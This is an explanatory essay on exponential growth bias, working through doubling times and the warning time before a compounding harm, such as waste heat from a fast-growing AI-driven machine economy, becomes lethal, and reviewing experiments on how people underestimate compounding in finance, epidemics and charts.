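# Exponential growth bias and the few doublings between detectable and catastrophic harm

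## Why do only seven doublings separate one percent from the whole?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each period, so the amount added rises with the total. Savings grow this way, and so do epidemics in their early weeks. People who estimate such growth by intuition mostly guess too low, a tendency researchers call exponential growth bias. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) cites earlier studies that found this bias in judgements about pollution and household finance.

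Misjudging how fast a savings account grows costs money. The same mistake is worse when the growing quantity is a harm that would kill most people if it became large enough. Such a harm might come from a machine economy, in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work, including making more machines. The argument for worrying about this has four steps.

1. A machine economy compounds. At present a shortage of workers limits physical production, because a factory cannot turn out the people who would staff the next factory. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this limit disappears once AI can do the work that humans do (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Output then goes back into more capacity, robot workers included, and the larger capacity yields more output. Binder's estimate is that physical production could double roughly every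 year.
2. A physical side effect grows along with production. Heat is the plainest case. All the energy that an economy uses ends up as waste heat, as Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, stress, and the planet has to radiate that heat into space. A factory can put a filter on a chimney, but no filter removes heat.
3. People notice the side effect late and then misjudge the rest. While it is small it is easy to overlook or to put down to something else, and once it is plain to see, exponential growth bias makes the remaining time look longer than it is.
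4. Institutions need time. Somebody has to measure the harm, agree with others on a remedy and enforce it, and the harm goes on doubling meanwhile. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, already warns that rapid large-scale deployment can outpace environmental governance, and it has far slower growth in view than a yearly doubling of all industry.

None of this requires an AI takeover, or any human or machine that intends harm. *TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, compares a self-sustaining network of automated industries to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons swimmers as a by-product.

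How much time institutions have to respond depends on how fast the harm doubles, how big it is when people notice it, and how big it has to be to kill.

### From growth rate to doubling time

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while compounding growth multiplies by the same factor. A harm at 1 percent of the level that would kill most people would take 99 years to reach that level if it grew by one percentage point a year, but less than seven years if it doubled every year.

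The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, both harms are at 2 percent. After two years, one is at 3 percent and the other at 4, a gap that a rough measurement could easily miss. Someone with only these early measurements could defend either forecast, even though the forecasts differ by more than ninety years.

The handiest way to describe compounding growth is by its doubling time, T, the time the quantity takes to become twice as large. If a quantity grows continuously at a rate r, its size after a time t is its starting size multiplied by e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. It has doubled when e^(rT) equals 2, and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

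T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r.

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Albert Bartlett estimates doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth per year, which people can do in their heads. (The 70 is 100 times 0.693, rounded up.) Something that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, and something that grows by 2 percent doubles in about thirty-five.

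The formula is for continuous growth, but people often quote a percentage that takes effect once per period. Using that percentage in the formula gives a doubling time that is slightly too short, which matters more as growth gets faster. Schonger and Sele describe an imaginary epidemic both as growing 9 percent a day and as doubling every 8 days. Putting 0.09 into the continuous formula gives 7.7 days, while the exact rule for growth in steps, T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), gives 8.0. At a few percent a year, the difference is too small to matter.

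The difference between continuous and annual compounding matters at the growth rates proposed for a machine economy. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the maximum rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself between 1 and 2 per year. Because the growth is continuous, a rate of 1 per year multiplies the economy by 2.7 in a year and doubles it about every eight months, whereas 100 percent growth compounded annually would double it once a year. A rate of 2 per year doubles it about every four months.

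The danger depends on how fast the harm doubles, which may differ from how fast the economy does. Suppose output doubles every year while cleaner methods cut the damage per unit of output at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. The harm then grows at a continuous rate of 0.49 per year instead of 0.69, and it doubles every 17 months instead of every 12. To keep the harm constant, cleaner methods would have to halve the damage per unit every year for as long as the economy kept doubling.

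Harms that accumulate, such as a pollutant that nothing removes, follow nearly the same rule. Nachtrieb and Smith give a formula for the running total of energy use that grows exponentially, in which each doubling time adds more to the total than all the earlier ones combined. After the early period, the accumulated stock doubles about as often as the yearly flow.

### The warning time

We need three definitions to apply this to danger. The detection level, D, is the size at which people first notice a harm and recognise it as a harm. A reading that everyone takes for noise or a local nuisance does not count as detection. (In one of the fictional scenarios in Critch and Russell's *TASRA*, the world passes its turning point and the people in it cannot tell.) The lethal level, L, is the size at which the harm would kill most or all people. The warning time, W, is the time the harm takes to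 grow from D to L.

If the harm stands at D when the clock starts and doubles every T, its size after a time t is

D × 2^(t/T).

At the end of the warning time this equals L, so 2^(W/T) = L/D. The logarithm to base 2 answers the question of how many doublings it takes to multiply something by a given factor. Taking it on both sides gives

W = T × log₂(L/D).

The warning time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between detection and the lethal level. If people detect the harm at 1 percent of the lethal level, L/D is 100, and log₂(100) = ln 100 / ln 2 = 4.605 / 0.693 = 6.64. Below are the doublings one by one, next to a harm that starts at the same size and adds one percentage point each time.

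| Doubling times since detection | Harm that doubles (percent of L) | Harm that adds one point (percent of L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 |

A harm that starts at 1 percent and keeps doubling passes 100 percent after about 6.64 doublings, roughly two thirds of the way through the seventh. How long that takes depends entirely on the doubling time, T. A harm that grows by 3 percent a year, a familiar rate of economic growth, doubles about every 23 years, which leaves about 153 years of warning. If the harm doubles every year, the warning time is 6.6 years, and at the rates in the LessWrong post it is between 2.3 and 4.6 years. The response lag, the time from detection until action stops the growth, has to fit within the warning time.

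Nachtrieb and Smith derive an expression of the same form by asking how long growing energy demand takes to reach various physical ceilings. For each ceiling they get t = k/r, where r is the growth rate. For a ceiling on yearly energy use, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to present demand. Since the doubling time T is ln 2 / r, the two formulas are the same formula in different units. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. In their tables, a limit with k = 10 is 1,000 years away at 1 percent growth and 67 years away at 15 percent.

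The result depends much less on the sizes. The 1 percent is a round number chosen for convenience, and real harms may be detected well above or below it. Detection at a tenth of 1 percent would leave 9.97 doublings, and detection at 10 percent would leave 3.32. Monitoring that is ten times as sensitive therefore detects any such harm about 3.3 doublings earlier, though those doublings take less time when the harm grows faster.

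This calculation rests on the strong assumption that T stays constant from detection to the end. Slower growth would lengthen the warning time, and faster growth would shorten it. Bartlett attached a similar caution to his own calculations about coal and oil. He called them first-order estimates of how long a fuel would last under steady growth, not predictions, and he did not expect production to climb exponentially until the last day and then drop to zero. Similarly, 6.64 doubling times is the warning time if growth stays steady, and the calculation cannot show whether something will change the growth rate.

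### Bartlett's bottle

In September 1969, Bartlett gave a group of pre-medical students a talk on the arithmetic of population growth, and he recalls giving versions of it 30 times by the end of 1975. The written version probably contains the clearest illustration of a growing quantity that meets a limit.

Bartlett imagines bacteria that divide once a minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59, a quarter full at 11:58, and one thirty-second full, or about 3 percent, at 11:55. Bartlett asks whether an average bacterium looking around at 11:55, with 97 percent of the space still open, would see a problem.

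The formula for W contains no term for how long the growth has already gone on, as the bottle illustrates. The bottle takes sixty doublings to fill. Counting back 6.64 of them from noon shows that it is 1 percent full at about 11:53, so the colony spends 89 percent of its hour below 1 percent. If the bacteria had started at dawn in an enormously larger bottle, they would still have gone from 1 percent to full in the last seven minutes. A long record of harmless growth therefore can't be used to predict how much time is left. It feels as though it could because that would work if growth were linear, when something that took 59 minutes to fill half a bottle would need another 59 to fill the other half.

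People can make the same error with correct figures. Bartlett describes a letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, whose author saw no problem with population growth in the valley because it had 15 times as much open land as developed land. Developed land was then one sixteenth of the total, four doublings from the end, like the bottle at 11:56. Four doublings can still give a town plenty of time, since each may take decades. A harm that doubles every year completes them in four years, and it reaches the halfway mark, when even a sceptic might concede that it is large, with one year left.

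Bartlett then supposes that a few bacteria realize at 11:58 that they are running out of space, start a search, and find three empty bottles at 11:59. The first bottle still fills at noon. Two are full by 12:01 and all four by 12:02, so quadrupling the space gives the bacteria only two more minutes.

In the formula, the new bottles multiply L by four, which adds log₂(4) = 2 doublings. Shelters or hardier crops would similarly raise L for a physical harm by letting people survive more of it. A fourfold gain in tolerance would be remarkable, but it would add only two doubling times to the warning. Slowing the growth lengthens the doubling time itself. If a harm detected at 1 percent of the lethal level doubles every two years instead of every year, the warning time rises from 6.6 years to 13.3. Raising the lethal level would add as much warning only if people could survive a hundred times as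 much of the harm.

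## Do people underestimate compounding growth?

Bartlett's bacteria are a parable, so they don't show that people would do as badly with real figures. Psychologists have been testing this since 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria ran what seems to be the first published experiment. They gave psychology students at Penn State the yearly values of a pollution index from 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive prediction for 1979. The researchers took 25,000 to be the correct answer, and 90 percent of the students guessed less than half of that.

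The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, which happens to be how fast a machine economy grows at the lower of the two rates in the LessWrong post.

### Problems with the pollution index

The experiment is not very good, though. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and points out that researchers cite it more and more anyway.

The figure of 25,000 for 1979 is wrong. The numbers are powers of e, rounded, with 1970 as year one, so the value for 1979 is e^10, or 22,026. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), a follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives 22,026 as the best prediction for the same five numbers. The error makes little difference to the result. With the correct value, "less than half" means below 11,013 instead of below 12,500, so only students who guessed between those two figures would be classified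 differently.

A bigger problem is that five numbers do not determine how a series continues. Repeatedly multiplying by the average yearly factor from 1970 to 1974 gives about 19,350, while using only the last year's factor gives about 20,900. Someone who expects pollution to level off will guess low without having misjudged any growth. The 1975 paper also gave no details of the other series it tested, so supporters and critics have been arguing over this one example for decades.

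A better test is to give people the growth rate, so that they don't have to infer a rule from a short series. When Schonger and Sele told Swiss university students that an imaginary epidemic was growing by 26 percent a day, 90 percent of them underestimated the number of cases after 30 days. The correct answer was about a million, and the median guess was 15,000.

People seem to underestimate exponential growth because of the compounding itself, not because they are bad at extending trends in general. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by naming a number. Participants extended the linear trends precisely and with hardly any bias, but they often underestimated the exponential ones.

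Wagenaar's later work also holds up better than his best-known experiment. In 1979 he and Timmers replaced the numbers with a picture of duckweed spreading on a pond. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019) reports that the pond study showed people underestimate fast growth even without numbers to confuse them. Trained professionals underestimated it too, as did students who had learned about the misperception beforehand.

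*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, which Wagenaar and Timmers published the year before, has its main finding in its title. More readings help a person who fits a curve to them, but apparently not a person who looks at them and guesses. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle an argument about a growing harm by waiting for a few more readings.

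People misjudge exponential change much less when the series falls. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, one index falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the best prediction five years later is 3. About a quarter of the participants in the numerical conditions gave answers that met the statistical norm. One reason may be that a falling quantity like this cannot go below zero, so anyone who continues the series downwards will be wrong by a few hundred at most, while a forecast for a rising series can be wrong by twenty thousand.

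### Putting a number on the error

Wagenaar and Sagaria also proposed a formula for what people perceive. Suppose a quantity starts at size κ and grows by a fraction ρ in every period, so that its true size after t periods is κ(1 + ρ)^t. In their model, a person perceives

α × κ × (1 + ρ)^(βt).

β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the exponent. α is at least 1 and raises the whole guess, which makes up for some of the shortfall. Stango and Zinman, economists who brought the subject into household finance in 2009, examined the case in which α is 1. β is then the only parameter, and the perceived exponent is a fixed fraction of the true one.

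Underestimating the exponent is equivalent to overestimating the doubling time. If the real doubling time is T, the person acts as though it were T/β. Someone whose β is one half treats a harm that doubles every year as if it doubled every two years.

Estimates of β in the early experiments were much lower than one half. *Extrapolation of exponential time series* gives a typical value below 0.2, with α at 1 or slightly above. If β is 0.2 and α is 1, a person perceives growth by a factor of 2.72 a year as growth by a factor of 1.22. Continuing the pollution index from 148 at that pace gives about 400 for 1979, even less than the 613 a person would reach by adding the last year's increase, 93, five more times.

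Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, use a different one-parameter model, which they built for interest rates. They imagine that a person's money sits partly in an account that compounds and partly under the mattress. If the interest rate is i and the person's accuracy is a, then after t periods one euro seems to have become

(1 + a × i)^t + (1 − a) × i × t.

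With a at 1, the second term vanishes and the person has the growth exactly right. With a at 0, the first term is just 1, and the person sees simple interest, which is a straight line. (Schonger and Sele write this model as a plain weighted average of the straight line and the true curve. The two versions agree at both ends and differ somewhat in between.)

At 5 percent a year, compounded, €1,000 grows to 1,000 × 1.05^20, or €2,653, in 20 years. With simple interest, it would earn €50 a year and reach €2,000. A person whose a is 0.6 expects €2,206. The compounding part grows at 0.6 × 5 = 3 percent a year and reaches 1.03^20 = 1.806, and the other part adds 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.4, for a total of 2.206 times the original sum.

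The table repeats the calculation for other dates. Its last column shows the guesses of a person who shrinks the exponent, with β set to 0.71 so that the guess at 20 years matches simple interest.

| Years | True value | Simple interest (a = 0) | Levy and Tasoff's model, a = 0.6 | Shrunken exponent, β = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,050 | €1,050 | €1,050 | €1,035 |
| 5 | €1,276 | €1,250 | €1,259 | €1,189 |
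| 20 | €2,653 | €2,000 | €2,206 | €2,000 |
| 40 | €7,040 | €3,000 | €4,062 | €4,000 |

The first row is the best argument for Levy and Tasoff's version. After one year there is no interest on interest, so a person who neglects compounding should still get the right answer. Three quarters of their sample got such questions exactly right. If they had shrunk the exponent instead, they would already have been €15 short.

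Another weakness of the shrunken exponent is that β can vary even when a person estimates growth the same way each time. Someone who always draws a straight line has a β of 0.71 in the savings example. If the same person drew a straight line for a quantity that doubles every year for seven years, they would guess 8 times the starting size instead of 128. Since 8 is 2³ and 128 is 2⁷, their β would be 3/7, or 0.43. A β from a savings experiment is therefore of little use for predicting how someone will judge faster growth.

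Levy and Tasoff's a does not have this defect for straight-line guessers, and it can give a rough idea of how the speed of growth affects the error. At 5 percent for 20 years, a person with an a of 0.6 guesses 83 percent of the true value. Over seven yearly doublings, the formula predicts that the same person will guess 1.6⁷ + 0.4 × 7, or about 30, which is 23 percent of the true 128. Nobody seems to have checked whether people keep the same a at such speeds, so the 30 is only an illustration. But in every model here, a person with a fixed amount of bias goes further wrong as growth gets faster or lasts longer.

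The size of the error also depends on the time unit of the growth rate. Money that grows by 1 percent a day becomes 37.8 times as large in a year. A person who neglects compounding and knows only the daily rate will expect 4.65 times, because 365 additions of 1 percent come to 365 percent. The same person would get the one-year total right if given the yearly rate.

It is clearer that people guess low than which formula best describes their guesses. In *Perception of inflation* (1984), Jones reanalysed data on inflation judgements from another psychologist, Keren, and argued that a polynomial fits them better than an exponential with the wrong exponent. (A polynomial is built from powers of time, such as t², and any exponential growth eventually overtakes it.) Schonger and Sele call all such formulas "as-if" models, which predict people's answers but may have nothing to do with how people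 reach them.

### Savings and debt

Levy and Tasoff made the best measurement of how common the bias is. They asked a representative sample of the US population ten questions, each about the relative value of two financial assets, and paid people for accuracy. People answered online at home and could use a financial calculator or ask a friend.

Even so, about a third of them came out as fully biased, with an a of 0. The median a was 0.6, and 96 percent of the sample had an a below 1. But that 96 percent includes people who fell only slightly short, and Levy and Tasoff concede that they measured a with considerable error. Those caveats less easily explain why a third of people ignored compounding altogether. Accuracy had no correlation with age or education, so neither experience with money nor schooling seems to reduce the bias.

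People who underestimate compounding should find saving less attractive and borrowing cheaper than they really are. Stango and Zinman looked for signs of this in two American surveys of household finances, from 1977 and 1983, which included a question about the interest on a loan. Households that made larger errors on that question had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, owned fewer stocks and had lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different, which also fits the model.

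One survey question is weak evidence. Levy and Tasoff object that people weren't paid for answering it correctly, that it required several steps of arithmetic, and that people could get it wrong just by not knowing what loans usually cost. Their own ten questions nevertheless led to a similar result. Full accuracy was associated with 55 to 90 percent more accumulated assets than full bias, after controlling for income, education and age. Part of this association could arise because people who save a lot watch their balances grow and may learn about compounding that way.

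McGowan and colleagues asked 77 members of the Irish public, who had volunteered for a television programme about personal finance, what €1,000 would be worth at 5 percent a year. The median answer was almost correct for 5 years, but for 20 years it was 84 percent of the true value, or about €2,230. (McGowan and colleagues describe 84 percent as the straight-line answer, but the straight line gives €2,000, which is 75 percent.) Levy and Tasoff's median American, with an a of 0.6, would say €2,206. The agreement may be luck, since the Irish sample was small and self-selected. Although the typical person underestimated, at least a quarter of the group overshot by 18 percent or more, and nine people guessed more than double the correct amount.

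The same people did far worse when McGowan and colleagues asked about paying in €1,000 every year. At 20 years the median answer was 60 percent of the correct one. At 40 years it was 34 percent, or about €43,000, which is only €3,000 more than the payments themselves. Part of this error came from losing track of how much had been paid in, rather than from misjudging growth. Levy and Tasoff likewise concluded that people "also cannot add", after finding that a third of the answers to such questions in their sample were below the sum of the contributions.

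This is a bad sign for how well people judge harms that accumulate. A pollutant that stays in the air or soil builds up with each year's emissions, so it resembles a savings plan more than a single deposit. The comparison is loose, since a pollutant earns no interest and the yearly additions increase in a growing economy. But people who cannot add up forty equal payments are unlikely to do better with payments that keep doubling.

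### Do people know that they are wrong?

People who know they misjudge exponential growth can look the answer up or ask someone, so the error does less damage. But Levy and Tasoff reported in 2017 that people overestimate how well they judge it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) also reports both gross underestimation and overconfidence.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) examines in more detail what people understand about their own mistakes. Some errors are arithmetic, meaning the person knows what to calculate but can't do it mentally. A calculator removes these errors, but not conceptual ones, where the person doesn't know what to calculate.

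The three researchers therefore had business students answer 14 questions about household finance twice, first without a calculator and then with one. They measured each answer's absolute error as a percentage of the true value. They counted the error that remained with the calculator as conceptual and the error it removed as arithmetic. The simplest questions asked for the future value of one investment. Harder ones combined two growth processes, such as an investment and its fees, and the hardest involved a savings plan whose payments each grow for a different length of time.

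After each question in the first round, the students stated how likely they were to have come within 10 percent of the correct answer and how much they would pay to have their calculator answer count instead. The computer then drew a price at random, and a student who had offered more than that price bought the calculator answer at that price. Under this rule, a student does best by offering exactly what they expect the calculator to be worth.

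The students were strongly overconfident, yet on average they offered too much for a calculator, sometimes far more than it gained them. Cordes and colleagues had expected overconfident people to offer too little for help. The students' offers depended mostly on how unsure they felt and very little on the calculator's actual benefit. They wanted a calculator when a question seemed hard, but on the hard questions they often did not know what to type into it. Foltice and Langer had found in 2017 that a calculator can even make answers worse, because people trust a wrong formula over their common sense.

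So these students had some idea that they were making mistakes but misunderstood why. This matters for judging physical harm, which is rarely as simple as one deposit at one interest rate. Production grows, cleaner methods remove some of the damage, and part of what remains accumulates, which looks much more like the experiment's hardest questions than its easiest.

Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it either. Near the end of their study, Schonger and Sele showed the students the 26-percent question again and asked how most other participants had done. Of those who had seen the growth rate, 83 percent correctly thought that most others had guessed too low. But 90 percent of this group had also guessed too low, so a large majority must have shown the bias themselves and recognised it in others.

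### Does expertise help?

Institutions don't usually rely on the intuition of students or television volunteers. They ask experts, and the evidence on experts is mixed.

McGowan and colleagues report that people who know compound interest and inflation well can show less of the bias, citing Keren's older work and Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), who studied how laypeople and experts judge economic growth. But professionals guessed low in the 1970s experiments. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review of the bias in epidemics, also mentions reports of it among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

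A small experiment by McGowan and colleagues may explain why both can be true. At a conference on economics and psychology, they asked 39 people, almost all academic researchers, what €1,000 would be worth after 30 years at 5 percent a year. Participants had 30 seconds and no calculator. The median answer, €4,500, was close to the correct €4,322, but many individual answers were far off. The middle half ranged from 58 to 393 percent of the true value, or from about €2,500 to about €17,000.

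These researchers knew they had to correct for compounding, and as a group they corrected by about the right amount. Their individual corrections were very rough, however, and a quarter of them gave answers nearly four times the true value or higher. On this evidence, expertise removes much of the tendency to assume linear growth, but experts' estimates still vary widely. An institution that can average many experts' estimates may therefore do quite well, while one that relies on a single adviser could be badly wrong in either direction.

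Forecasts of AI progress are closer to the subject, because the speed of a machine economy depends on how fast AI improves. But they are not a clean test of exponential growth bias. In the experiments, the growth rate is known and constant, whereas a forecaster has to judge whether a trend will continue, and may predict too little progress because of a reasonable doubt that turns out to be mistaken.

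The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, concluded in 2026 that its median expert's forecasts were too low and that AI was progressing faster than those forecasts implied. Experts would make this error if they, like other people, treated exponential growth as linear, but excessive caution would have the same effect.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, overestimated how fast AI would progress. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and progress accelerates within a few years. When the group later graded the scenario against events, it found that events were moving more slowly. The forecasters had compounding in mind and still overshot, a bit like the academics who estimated that €1,000 would grow to €17,000.

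Expert forecasts are not always too low, so a planner can't correct them by raising them all by a standard amount. Doing so here would have improved the Institute's median forecast but made the one in *AI 2027* worse.

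## What makes the error smaller?

People judge growth better when they see the same facts in another form, but raising every forecast by a standard amount doesn't work. Most of the evidence dates from 2020, when researchers could test exponential growth bias on a real harm that was doubling every few days.

### One doubling at a time

In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three experiments with Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). They first asked participants how many coronavirus cases the United States had had on each of the past five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent, and their averaged guesses lay close to a straight line.

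These participants' guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they weren't simply underestimating the size of the epidemic. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, but they also overestimated the early numbers more. The guesses were about the past week, so the bias affects how people remember growth as well as how they forecast it.

Lammers and colleagues then gave a three-sentence warning to randomly chosen members of a new group. These participants read that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that the number was doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week curved upwards more than those of participants who had not read the warning, but still fell short of the real figures. They also expressed more support for social distancing. Because the warning both described the bias and gave the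 doubling time, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

The last experiment was cleaner, because everyone knew the current number of cases and the doubling time. Some participants guessed the number of cases on day 15 directly, while others first wrote down guesses for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173 percent higher, or about 2.7 times as high, and this group too was more in favour of distancing. With cases doubling every three days, 15 days means five doublings, which multiply the number of cases by 32. Hardly anyone can multiply by 32 intuitively, but most people can double a number five times if they write down each result.

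Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment in November 2020 with 124 German students, most of them in their first semester. They expected less bias because the students had just finished school mathematics and had been hearing about exponential growth for months. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and had to estimate the number for 9 April without a calculator. Continued doubling gives 1.6 million. Students who worked in steps gave estimates on average 142 percent higher than the others'. But they had also been advised to double the number every three days, which the others had to work out for themselves, so part of the gain may come from that hint.

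Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and found that many participants had given absurdly high numbers even for the first three-day step. They think that 10 to 15 percent had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random, which makes the 173 percent figure unreliable. The German students' answers show no such pattern, so their similar result is better evidence that the steps help.

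### Time gained instead of cases avoided

The epidemic that grows by 26 percent a day comes from an experiment on wording in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020). Schonger and Sele described it to 459 Swiss students from outside science and engineering while Switzerland's universities and most of its shops were closed. The epidemic starts with 974 cases in an imaginary country and would reach about a million after 30 days. Measures such as distancing would slow the growth to 9 percent a day, which would reduce that total to about 13,000.

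The students estimated, without a calculator, either how many cases the measures would prevent in 30 days or how much time the country would gain before reaching a million cases. Some saw the daily growth rates, and others saw the equivalent doubling times of 3 and 8 days.

| Information | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who undervalued the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates | Cases avoided | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
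| Doubling times | Cases avoided | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Growth rates | Time gained | 50 days | 60 days | 44% |
| Doubling times | Time gained | 50 days | 50 days | 36% |

When the question was framed in growth rates and cases, as newspapers and officials usually do, the typical student estimated less than 1 percent of the measures' real benefit. Using doubling times instead of growth rates raised the median estimate almost tenfold, but it was still only a twelfth of the correct number. Asking about the time gained instead of cases made far more difference. Individual students could still be badly wrong, but their errors were no longer mostly in the same direction.

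Counting doublings makes the error smaller because it replaces compounding with addition: each doubling adds one to a quantity's base-2 logarithm. Going from 974 cases to a million takes almost exactly ten doublings. That is 30 days if cases double every 3 days and 80 days if they double every 8, so the measures gain 50 days. To find the number of cases avoided, a student has to compound once at each speed and subtract one result from the other.

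Warning time works the same way. If a harm is ten doublings from a threshold, each extra month of doubling time adds ten months before the harm reaches the threshold.

Luck may have made the students seem slightly better at estimating than they were. Their median estimate of how long the unchecked epidemic would take to reach a million cases was exactly right, at 30 days, whether they had seen growth rates or doubling times. But someone with no idea might also guess a month. Luck is a less likely explanation for the slower epidemic, where the correct answer was 80 days and the median estimate was 90 days among students shown growth rates and 80 among those shown doubling times.

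### Why slowing growth seems to achieve so little

The students who had to estimate cases made another mistake besides misjudging growth. Each estimated the number of cases without the measures, the number with them, and the number the measures avoided. If misjudging growth had been their only mistake, each student's third estimate would have equaled the difference between the first two.

Most students who were first asked how many cases the measures would avoid gave a smaller number than their own later answers implied. This was true of 66 percent of those given growth rates and 76 percent of those given doubling times. With doubling times, the median forecast was 256,000 cases without the measures and 15,000 with them, a difference of 241,000, but the median estimate of cases avoided was 82,000.

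Perhaps people react to the change in the growth rate itself. Lowering daily growth from 26 percent to 9 percent looks like a cut to about a third, but after 30 days it leaves about one seventy-seventh as many cases. Whatever the cause, the mistake matters for a harm that keeps doubling, because slowing the growth is a very effective way to gain warning time. People undervalue slowing the growth most when its benefit is described as damage avoided.

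Schonger and Sele note that faster growth also made the bias more common, which fits models of the bias. Among students who saw growth rates, 65 percent underestimated the epidemic that grew by 9 percent a day, and 90 percent underestimated the one that grew by 26 percent. Among those who saw doubling times, the shares were 41 and 67 percent.

The students' awareness of the bias did not protect them from it and gave them little idea of when to correct for it. In both groups that answered in days, 66 percent thought that most others had named too long a time. Only 42 percent had done so when given growth rates, and 21 percent when given doubling times. The students expected the bias even where the wording had largely removed it. This is a reason to suspect that the doubling time in the American three-sentence warning helped more than the caution did.

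### Charts and raw numbers

Most people followed the pandemic's growth on charts, which may have been a poor choice. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) recruited 334 people in 43 countries through Mechanical Turk and paid them extra for accurate predictions. Participants saw three weekly case counts from a real but unnamed country and predicted the next two. In the later stages of these epidemics, the actual count two weeks ahead averaged about 56,000, while the median prediction was 18,000.

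The median participant missed 42 percent of the doublings over one week and 46 percent over two weeks. In Wagenaar's formula, with α at 1, these errors correspond to β values of 0.58 and 0.54. These participants still guessed far too low, but they did much better than those of the 1970s, whose β was typically below 0.2.

Some participants saw the three counts on a graph and others saw them as plain numbers. Those who saw the numbers showed less bias, probably because a person who reads 100, 500 and 2,500 can notice that each count is five times the last, while on an ordinary graph the first two points both lie near the bottom.

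Banerjee and colleagues also found, which puzzled them, that people in countries with at least 1,000 cases showed more bias than people in countries with fewer than 100. Lammers and colleagues, by contrast, had suggested that people are readier to understand exponential growth when the threat affects everyone's life and is in the news. The countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that living through an epidemic makes judgement worse, but it provides no evidence that experience corrects the bias.

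A graph with a logarithmic axis might work better than one with an ordinary (linear) axis. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so 10 is as far from 1 as 100 is from 10. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and Ciccione and colleagues found that people can extend straight lines with hardly any bias.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested this in April 2020 on 122 volunteers, who first received a short explanation of logarithmic scales. They saw charts of the first 20 days of an imaginary virus and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The axis was linear or logarithmic, and it ended either at 1,000 cases, which suited the data, or at 10,000, as it might on a chart that also showed a country with a worse outbreak.

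People gave the lowest estimates with a linear axis that went up to 10,000. With a logarithmic axis, the range made no difference, and estimates were close to correct for the slowest virus, which grew by an average of 31 percent a day. But for the three fastest viruses, the logarithmic axis was mostly no better than a linear axis fitted to the data. Much of the underestimation with linear charts may therefore come from an axis that is too long. People who chart a growing harm will be tempted to extend the axis to the lethal level. On such a linear chart, a harm detected at 1 percent of that level would spend its first four doublings in the bottom sixth of the chart.

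Many people can't read logarithmic axes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues showed 95 Lithuanian students charts of imaginary daily case counts for three countries. When asked for the number of cases in one country on a particular day, 86 percent of students with a linear chart chose the correct value, compared with 42 percent with a logarithmic one. On the logarithmic chart, the point lay halfway between 100 and 1,000, which means about 300, but many students took it for 500.

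But the logarithmic chart worked better when students had to predict whether the Czech outbreak, then at an early stage, would grow like the large Spanish one or the small Finnish one. With that chart, 96 percent correctly chose Spain, compared with 60 percent with the linear chart. When students had to predict a number, they guessed too low with the linear chart and too high with the logarithmic one. The half who studied computer science were more confident than the half who studied languages, but no more accurate.

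Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then explained the charts on two slides, added more labels to the axes and asked the same questions again. The computer scientists' success rate at reading the logarithmic value rose from 35 to 89 percent, while the language students' rose only from 50 to 58 percent. With the linear chart, the average prediction of a number whose true value was 640 rose from 414 to 615 among the computer scientists and from 282 to 406 among the language students. No group answered twice without seeing the slides, so some of this improvement may come from answering the questions a second time.

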